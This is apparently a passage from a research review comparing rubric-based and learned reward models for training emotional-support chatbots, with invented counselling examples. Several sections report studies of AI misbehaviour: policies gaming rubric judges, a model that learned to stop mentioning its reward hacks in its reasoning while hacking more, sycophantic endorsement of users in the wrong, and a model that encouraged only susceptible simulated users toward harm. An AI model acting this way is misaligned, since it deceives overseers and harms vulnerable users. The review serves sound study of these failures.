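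But a rule helps only if the judge model can apply it. The smallest judge labelled 44 percent of the statements correctly and the largest 94 percent. Replies to people who mentioned self-harm were supposed to acknowledge the person's feelings. Their style was poor at first and improved when training included more messages that mentioned self-harm. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as essay writing. Comforting someone is probably more like writing a good essay than like refusing a request correctly.

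### Checklists and rubrics for general tasks

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches on ordinary requests. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests, and a large judge model scored pairs of replies on every item. The reply with the higher weighted average was labeled as preferred, and a small model was then trained on these pairs with DPO. In other runs, two public reward models chose the preferred reply, or the same judge chose it without a checklist.

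| Who chose the preferred reply | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

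Only the checklists improved all five scores, but the title overstates the result. The first three benchmarks measure whether a reply follows explicit instructions, which suits a checklist. The last two measure general quality, with corrections for style or length, and the Skywork reward model did best on both. Someone upset about not being invited to a party rarely lists requirements for a reply, so the last two benchmarks may be more relevant to emotional support.

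As in the Echo-N1 experiment, accuracy on existing pairs was a poor predictor of success in training. On a standard test of reward models, Skywork identified the preferred reply in 93 percent of safety comparisons, while the checklists did so in only 71 percent. The paper warns against using checklists as a substitute for safety training.

The checklists could also be exploited. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly and suit its context.

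*Rubrics as Rewards* compares rubrics with judge models that have no rubric, not with learned reward models, so its evidence addresses a narrower question. It tested policies on 1,000 medical conversations and scored the responses with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge model used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the message and reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
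| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics added a little more, and those written by a model with access to a good answer worked about as well as those written by physicians. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. A developer of a counselling model who uses one general empathy rubric for every message might similarly lose much of the benefit.

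Written criteria don't necessarily encourage long replies. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on requests with about seven expert-checked criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 over three passes through the data and then declined. Replies to new requests became a third shorter, and more of them met every criterion. The study didn't train a model with a learned reward model for comparison, so it can't show that the written criteria caused the difference from cases like Echo-N1.

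A test in psychiatry suggests that learned reward models may capture form better than content. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compared a reward model's choices with a consensus of clinicians. Where both had a preference, they agreed on clarity and concision in all 152 pairs and on organisation in 70 of 72, but on clinical accuracy and completeness in only 147 of 205.

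### The missing experiment in counselling

No one seems to have published a study in which independent clinicians judged two counselling policies, one trained on clinicians' written criteria and the other on clinicians' preferences.

*TherapyGym* (2026) covers one half of this design. It used GRPO to train a policy on a judge model's scores for items from the CTRS, the rating scale for CBT therapists. A clinician from outside the project rated ten sessions from the trained model and ten from the untrained one, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.69 for the trained one. This is encouraging, but it is based on one person's ratings of 20 sessions, using the same scale that the training rewarded.

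Beikzadeh and colleagues combined the two approaches by having GPT-5 rank replies on written criteria. The clinicians in their study compared the trained model only with the untrained one.

A fair experiment could give two groups of clinicians the same number of hours, one to write and test criteria and the other to choose between replies. Both policies would need the same starting model, messages and training algorithm. The final judges would have to rate many conversations, since clinicians can disagree widely about overall quality.

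### What each approach gives up

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics are better in principle, because a single score can't express every dimension of quality. A rubric keeps a separate score for each criterion, which developers can inspect. But ordinary GRPO needs one number for each reply, so training with a rubric also loses much of this detail. For example, a reply that only names the hurt and one that only invites another explanation both earn 2 points on the rubric for the party message.

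*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate a reply's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets, much as an exam can give more weight to questions that separate strong from weak students. The method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of tasks, including medicine and science. But it assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That may be wrong for counselling, where a reply can become warmer by avoiding a useful question.

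Judging also takes more compute as the number of criteria grows. If GRPO samples eight replies and a judge checks ten criteria separately, each message requires 80 judgements, while a scalar model gives only eight scores. In the checklist study, scoring the filtered training data took 92 hours on a machine with eight powerful processors when the judge gave 25 scores per item. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours but made the results less consistent on difficult instructions. Learned reward models require most of their work earlier, when people compare thousands of replies.

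Neither approach automatically suits the individual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled choices can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests against one another. If 60 percent of people want comfort after the party and 40 percent want a question, the model learns to score comfort higher for everyone whose message looks the same. DPO has the same problem. A fixed rubric also imposes one standard, but people can see it and argue about it. Rubrics can also change with the conversation, as they do in CARE, the method from *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. However, CARE's rubric generator was also trained on pooled choices.

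The table compares written criteria applied by a judge model with a scalar model trained on people's choices.

| | Written criteria | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Anyone can read the criteria, but the judge's interpretation of them may be unclear | The score comes without reasons |
| Unstated qualities | Missing unless the judge happens to consider them | Can be learned from choices, along with irrelevant habits |
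| Cost | Few human labels, but many judgements for each reply | Thousands of human choices, then one quick score for each reply |
| Ease of correction | Edit a criterion and check how the judge applies it | Collect new pairs and train again |
| Fit to individuals | One standard for all, unless someone or something rewrites it for each person | An average of the raters' preferences, unless the model has information about the person |
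| Ways of being gamed | Meeting criteria only in wording, collecting easy points, exploiting the judge's mistakes | Length, style, flattery and other features that often accompany preferred replies |

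## How a model can satisfy the criteria without giving good support

A policy can score higher on a rubric than its replies deserve in two ways. The judge model may credit something that isn't in the reply, such as a reflection the policy never made. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the criteria may omit something important, such as whether the reply examines a mistaken belief. Developers need to know which is happening, because improving the judge model won't fix a missing criterion.

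Suppose a developer could measure a reply's true quality, *Q*, on the same scale as its reward. The difference between reward and quality would then have two parts:

$$R_{\text{judge}}-Q=\underbrace{(R_{\text{judge}}-R_{\text{rubric}})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{rubric}}-Q)}_{\text{incomplete criteria}}$$

*R*<sub>judge</sub> is the score the reply receives in training, and *R*<sub>rubric</sub> is the score it would receive if someone applied the rubric without mistakes.

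In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI studied both parts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. People asking such questions mostly want information rather than comfort, but many support models use the same training method.

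### Credit for things that aren't in the reply

For each subject, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges against a panel of three reference judges not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the criteria and the strong judge on 92 percent.

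Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested each policy on 300 questions. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*. *N_k* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *J_k* is 1 if all the reference judges reject the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a support policy newly earns credit for naming a feeling (weight 3), reflecting (2) and asking an open question (2), but none of the judges finds a reflection. The exploitation rate is then 2/7, or 29 percent. The measure is cautious, because the rate would have been zero if even one judge had accepted the reflection.

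| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge's rate was probably high from the start because the untrained model met so few criteria. The judge wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all the medical criteria, but the panel gave the untrained model only about a quarter of the available points, so false credit made up a large share of the credit the judge gave.

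The exploitation rate can rise because the policy collects more false credit or because it makes fewer real improvements. In the medical run with the weak judge, real improvement did stop. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. The policy still ended well above its starting point, so it both improved and hacked its reward during the run. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, and their exploitation rates started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

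GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis for each of 53,447 false credits, and the researchers grouped these into three kinds of error. The shares in the table come from the study, but the examples are invented and based on the message about the party.

| Judge error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the feeling and connects it to the photos | "You sound hurt." |
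| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Invites another explanation for the party | "Friendships can be complicated." |
| Accepts something on the same topic | 29.4% | Reflects the fear that the friendship was never real | "Trust matters so much between friends." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Judges may be especially prone to them when applying psychological criteria, because a counsellor's reply often implies things and the judge has to decide how much to read into it.

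The panel can be wrong too. When the researchers compared all the judges with medical experts' labels on a separate set of answers, the strong training judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for accuracy, and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. So some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved. The weak judge scored 76.3, about four points below the strong judge on these existing answers, but the difference between the two in training was very large.

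In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the judge to show that such flaws can cause this kind of failure. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. A model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

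The policy also tended to find a shortcut sooner if the shortcut appeared alongside good answers early in training. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is relevant to emotional support, where good replies often contain sympathetic phrases.

### Correct scores on incomplete criteria

The Scale AI researchers then looked for reward hacking that a strong judge doesn't prevent. They had the reference panel of three models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. The three models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

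| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Less than 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

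The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The share of these criteria met rose from 26 to 60 percent. A support model could similarly learn to end every reply by suggesting a therapist, whether or not the person needs one.

Rubrics probably tend to check for the features of a good answer because these are easier to list than all the ways an answer can go wrong. A counsellor can quickly write "names the client's feeling", but would need much longer to list every way of doing this badly, such as exaggerating the feeling, choosing the wrong one, or naming it when the client wants to move on.

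These results have some weaknesses. The study compares one written standard with another, because the panel without rubrics was still told to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims. No doctors judged which answers were better overall. The researchers also didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested their explanation directly. The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on questions from HealthBench, so the size of the effect depends on the questions.

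A strong judge still helped. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points after training with the strong judge, compared with 1.65 points with the weak one. The two problems can therefore compound, and a stronger judge fixes only one of them.

### A worked counselling rubric

An invented example shows how both problems could arise in counselling. The rubric gives 3 points for naming the person's feeling, 2 for reflecting what the person said and 2 for asking an open question. It also has a penalty item, with a weight of 1, for endorsing a distorted belief, here that the friend was pretending for fifteen years. The example uses the formula that gives credit for avoidance, so a reply earns that point by not endorsing the belief, and the maximum score is 8.

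Suppose the policy produces these three replies to the message about the party:

- **Endorses:** "It sounds like you're really hurt. You found out from the photos, and now you know she was pretending all along. How are you feeling now?"
- **Tests:** "That must really hurt. What else might explain it?"
- **Stays safe:** "It sounds like you're really hurt. You found out from the photos that your best friend had a party without you. How are you feeling now?"

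| Reply | Names the feeling (3) | Reflects (2) | Asks an open question (2) | Avoids endorsing the belief (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Tests | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 |
| Stays safe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8/8 |

The reply that endorses the belief scores higher than the one that tests it, because a reply loses 2 points for a missing reflection and only 1 for a harmful endorsement. A judge error could widen the gap. The words "now you know she was pretending all along" restate the person's own belief, so a judge might count them as part of the reflection, miss the endorsement and give the reply full marks.

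Raising the penalty's weight above 2 would make the testing reply score higher than the endorsing one, but the safe reply would still get full marks at any weight, because no criterion rewards examining the belief. If these three replies formed a GRPO group at the current weight, their advantages would be 0 for endorsing, −1.22 for testing and +1.22 for staying safe. The policy would move away from the only reply that helps the person question the conclusion.

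The safe reply may be the best of the three for someone who saw the photos an hour ago. But the same kind of reply would still get full marks under the rubric in the tenth turn, when the person has already answered "How are you feeling now?" nine times.

### The same tactics in reply after reply

Language models tend to follow a pattern when they comfort people, even without special training. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three models wrote 303 of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote 290. Annotators marked where each reply used any of ten tactics, such as validation, paraphrasing, advice and questioning.

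The models typically began a reply by paraphrasing and validating, then gave advice or information, and then alternated between encouragement and more advice. This template matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and 40 percent of the human ones. On another 1,000 posts, it matched 60 to 83 percent of replies from newer models and 6 percent of highly rated Reddit comments. In the first set, no model asked a question in more than 11 percent of its replies.

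The template describes the order of tactics and allows several at each step, so two replies that match it can still read quite differently. People who hadn't written the posts also rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71. Following a template is therefore not an obvious fault in a single reply. But these ratings don't measure how the person who wrote the post would react to the reply, or to getting the same sequence again the next time they wrote.

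*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, by some of the same researchers, measured how often supporters repeat themselves within a conversation. If a tactic appears in one reply, its stickiness is the probability that it appears in the next one too:

$$\text{stickiness}(T)=P(T\text{ in reply }t\mid T\text{ in reply }t-1)$$

Average stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three older language models. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result for people and models, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the repetition.

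The researchers then trained two small models with GRPO, using the learned reward model from the PsychoCounsel study. A separate judge model rated the results for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Supporter | Empathy score | Words per reply | Tactics per reply, out of 10 | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.90 | 21 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 3.60 | 70 | 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 4.42 | 199 | 6.4 | 0.65 |
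| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 3.75 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 4.62 | 205 | 6.6 | 0.67 |

Training raised both the empathy score and stickiness, but much of the repetition follows from the number of tactics in each reply. A model that picked an average of 6.4 of the ten tactics at random for each reply would repeat a given tactic about 64 percent of the time, almost exactly the measured rate. Training seems to have taught the models to put more into each reply, as the medical policy also learned to do. The models did this even though the researchers penalised long replies. In Echo-N1, by comparison, the policy gained reward from length alone.

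The test also made it hard for the models to avoid repetition, because the conversation history contained the human supporter's earlier replies rather than the model's own. In a real conversation, a model might vary its tactics more, or it might copy its earlier replies.

The empathy scores also warrant caution. The judge model agreed moderately well with experts (0.58 after correction for chance), but it rated the human supporters below both untrained models. The supporters may have been poor at giving support, or the scale may favour replies long enough to include several tactics.

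Adding a reward for using many different tactics within each reply led to a new kind of reward hacking, in which the two models used 8.6 and 8.8 of the ten tactics per reply. The judge's rating of their self-centredness rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one, probably because self-disclosure is one of the tactics. Rewarding a change of tactics from one reply to the next worked better, reducing the larger model's stickiness to 0.42 and giving it the highest empathy score, 4.67.

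There is little evidence about how much users mind repetition. In 69 rated conversations, people whose supporter repeated tactics more were somewhat less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29). That was the only significant result among eight tests, so it could easily be due to chance.

Other training runs have produced formulaic habits too, such as the stock lines of comfort in RLVER and the lengthy restatements that Baldo and colleagues penalised.

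### When stock phrases are harmless

Human therapists also use stock phrases. "That sounds really hard" gives a client time to think and shows that someone is listening. People with a background in psychology also had habits in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, where 91 percent of their replies paraphrased the post and 89 percent gave advice. A familiar phrase may even help if it makes a client feel understood.

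Whether a stock phrase does harm depends largely on the rest of the reply. "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" fits a missed party, a lost job or a forgotten birthday equally well. It is harmless at the start of a reply that goes on to discuss this fifteen-year friendship. As the entire reply, it offers some comfort but shows no understanding of the situation.

A stock phrase can also hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the person is mostly ashamed of the message they sent, and the policy writes "It sounds like you're angry with her". A careless judge might credit this because it has the form of a reflection, but the person now has to correct the policy or go along with a feeling they don't have. The risk is greater if someone has hinted at suicide and the policy answers with stock words of comfort instead of asking about it.

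A phrase that helps in the first reply may sound automatic by the fifth. MITI coders usually stop crediting an affirmation that keeps recurring, but a judge model given only one reply at a time will keep awarding it the same points.

Even a phrase that does clients no harm can make the reward less informative. When a therapist says "You felt left out", this is some evidence of listening, because a therapist who wasn't listening would often get it wrong. But training favours phrases that score well with almost any message. If a policy can get a high empathy score with such a phrase, the score no longer shows whether the policy has understood the client, and training does less to improve its understanding.

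### Scoring the reasoning behind a reply

A reply may not show whether the policy has understood the person, so some developers also score what the policy writes before replying. PERM and MIThinker both reward an analysis of the client's situation. This could encourage deeper understanding, but a policy may also learn to write analyses that score well and then not use them in its reply.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning also risks teaching it to stop mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. When training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent there. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26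 percent, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. A support policy that writes "agreeing will please this client" in its reasoning could learn to omit the sentence and still agree, and developers would lose one of their clearest warnings.

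## Approval of users who are in the wrong

Suppose the person who missed the party writes again: "I told our whole group chat that she's a fake. Was that wrong?" A good reply may have to say that it was, at least partly. Few people enjoy hearing this, so a reward based on how the person feels right after reading the reply can train the model not to say it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them much less often. People who talked to the more endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its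 replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left people less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions right after the conversation, so it can't show whether fewer people actually apologised.

### Changing only who the clients are

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether learning from clients' reactions makes a model endorse people who are in the wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVER's method and client profiles, varying only the share of simulated clients who privately want approval. They did not tell the model what each client wanted. They trained three models at each of 0, 24.6 and 50 percent approval-seekers, and one at 12 percent.

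RLVER's own share is 24.6 percent. This matches the combined share of the 66 clients who want agreement that they are not at fault and the 57 who want praise, so the group probably includes both.

The researchers then gave each model 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. The Reddit community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two judge models from different families, given no information about which model had written each reply, labelled it as endorsing the poster, challenging the poster or doing neither. Two human annotators agreed on 132 of 150 sample replies. On those 132, the judges' labels matched the annotators' at least 96 percent of the time on whether a reply endorsed the poster.

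The untrained model endorsed 34 percent of the at-fault authors, and the models trained without approval-seekers stayed between 34 and 36 percent. Each additional 10 percentage points of approval-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault authors by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking the model for honesty did not measurably limit the rise in endorsement of at-fault authors. In one version of the test, the author ended the post by asking the model to say so directly if they were in the wrong. Across the six models trained with 24.6 or 50 percent approval-seekers, training raised endorsement by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by less than 4 points.

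Individual runs varied a lot, so the overall trend is clearer than the effect of any particular share of approval-seekers. For example, among at-fault authors who asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 13 points in one run with 24.6 percent approval-seekers, but by only 11 points in one with 50 percent.

Among models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, those trained with more approval-seekers still endorsed users in the wrong more. The comparison matters because models trained with more approval-seekers also drifted further, which could have explained the result. Most of the effect also remained when the reward was a judge model's rating of the whole conversation, even though the rating instructions didn't mention agreement.

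### Why pleasing a minority can pay

An invented example shows how a minority of clients can change the replies everyone gets. Suppose that endorsing a client who wants approval raises the reward by 0.4, while endorsing anyone else lowers it by 0.1. If a share *p* of clients want approval and the policy can't tell who they are, endorsing everyone changes the average reward by:

$$0.4p-0.1(1-p)=0.5p-0.1$$

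This is positive once *p* exceeds 20 percent. The table compares it with endorsing only the approval-seekers, which would require knowing who they are.

| Share of approval-seekers | Change in reward from endorsing everyone | Change in reward from endorsing only approval-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 12% | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| 24.6% | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.15 | +0.20 |

A policy that maximised this reward would switch from endorsing nobody to endorsing everybody when the share of clients who want approval reaches 20 percent. A weak KL penalty would make this switch only slightly more gradual. With a β of 0.01 and a starting model that endorses 34 percent of the time, the best policy would endorse about 1 percent of the time when 12 percent of clients want approval, and 84 percent of the time when 24.6 percent do.

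In the experiment, endorsement of at-fault authors rose gradually with the share of approval-seekers instead of switching at a threshold. Even the model trained with 12 percent approval-seekers endorsed more at-fault authors than the untrained model did. Clients probably differ in how much they gain or lose from endorsement, so there may be no single threshold. Training also lasted only 100 steps, which may be too few for the policy to reach the maximum reward.

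Other clients may also have minded endorsement less than the example assumes. During training, endorsement of clients who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 percent. It was hard to tell from their opening messages what they wanted, and the policy rarely tried a challenging reply, so GRPO had few chances to reinforce such replies for the clients who would have preferred them. The result fits the formula by Shapira and colleagues, in which agreement tends to increase when agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average.

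### Telling the cases apart but endorsing more readily

A model might endorse more at-fault authors because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it endorses more people overall while telling the cases apart as well as before. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose a model scores how innocent each author seems and endorses everyone above a cutoff. Less accurate scores would make the model treat innocent and at-fault authors more alike, while a lower cutoff alone would make it endorse more of both.

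Let *H* be the share of not-at-fault authors whom the model endorses and *F* the share of at-fault authors whom it endorses. The function *z* converts each share to a position on a standard bell curve, where 50 percent becomes 0. Discrimination *d′* and the criterion *c*, which corresponds to the cutoff, are then:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The untrained model endorsed 61 percent of the not-at-fault authors and 34 percent of the at-fault ones. The last column of the table shows the endorsement rates calculated by changing this model's *d′* and *c* by the average amounts found for a 50-point increase in approval-seekers, based on one judge's labels.

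| | Untrained | With 50% approval-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses authors not at fault | 61% | 79% |
| Endorses authors at fault | 34% | 49% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.07 | −0.39 |

The criterion fell substantially, while discrimination did not fall and may have risen slightly. With the other judge's labels, the criterion fell even further and discrimination barely changed. Training the model to recognise fault better would therefore do little about this problem, because the model had not lost that ability.

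Training also led the model to endorse more people who had done nothing wrong, which may be welcome. An endorsement was weak evidence of innocence even before training. If equal numbers of authors were at fault and not at fault, the rates in the table imply that 64 percent of endorsed authors were not at fault before training and 61 percent after. The main harm is that the model told many more people who were at fault that they weren't.

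### When the model knows who wants approval

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with each client's goal included in either the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or the client's first message. These models endorsed at least 96 percent of people who stated that they wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault. They endorsed at-fault people with other goals less often than the untrained model did, by 5 to 33 points depending on the run and the judge. Including the goal did not make endorsement depend more closely on fault.

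Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found a more dangerous kind of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Users described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior, while users described as independent did not.

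Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. In the invented example, endorsing everybody when 2 percent want approval would lower the average reward by 0.09, but endorsing only those 2 percent would still raise it. A small group can therefore lose its protection from exploitation once the policy can identify its members.

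When the model wrote out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, its scores on two sycophancy benchmarks were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The policy in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment was in a similar position. But both studies used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of theirs easy to exploit. The studies show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

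### Benchmarks that missed the change

Developers relying on standard benchmarks would have had little warning of the change Zhang and colleagues found. Models trained with approval-seekers endorsed people who were in the wrong 6 to 25 points more often, but the Qwen models' scores on an established set of sycophancy tests stayed within about 4 points of the untrained model's. Scores on EQ-Bench 3 didn't follow the share of approval-seekers.

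The Reddit posts came from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy. Its measure of emotional validation did not detect the change either. The measure is fairly reliable, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 between human raters, but it measures validation rather than endorsement.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy separately from how well a model acknowledges the user's feelings. A language model plays a user who pressures the tested model over five messages, and a judge then rates the conversation on each measure. If the person who missed the party insists "I need you on my side" and the model switches to calling the friend a fake, it fails on sycophancy. If the person instead produces a message in which the friend admits to pretending, the model should change its view.

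Eight widely used models either gave in under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. A developer who looked only at the sycophancy score would count the second result as a success.

Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other teams had trained for empathy. They predicted beforehand that two of them would endorse at-fault authors who asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from. The prediction held for a version of RLVER trained with GRPO, where endorsement rose by 3 to 6 points. It failed for MINT-4B, where endorsement did not rise according to one judge and rose by less than 3 points according to the other.

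Including those two, five of the six models with usable replies showed an increase according to both judges. The most striking increase was in Kardia-R1, which endorsed 64 percent of these authors, compared with 30 percent for its starting model. Its reward didn't come from a simulated client's reaction, so approval-seeking clients can't simply explain its increase.

The controlled experiment is also limited because it mainly used one small model and one simulator. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, also endorsed more at-fault authors after training with 50 percent approval-seekers, but its endorsement rate rose by 6 points in one run without any approval-seekers, so part of that increase had another cause. The test covered only single replies to English posts, and its standard of fault was the opinion of Reddit users who had read only the author's side. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment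 with real clients.

### Is warmth to blame?

Training a model to sound warm may make it less honest even if no client rewards agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models on 3,667 replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged.

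The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better.

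Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and also trained models on the original replies without changing their tone. The table gives the share of correct answers on two of their tests, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

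| Test | Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original replies lowered TruthfulQA scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. On TriviaQA, the warm replies lowered scores more in two of the three models. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the drop comes from training on conversations that are unlike the test questions.

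In the control experiments, cold replies did no harm in one study, but unchanged replies did harm in the other. This may be because rewriting a reply can change its quality as well as its tone. GPT-4o rewrote both the cold and the warm replies in the *Nature* study, so comparing them is fairer in this respect. However, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

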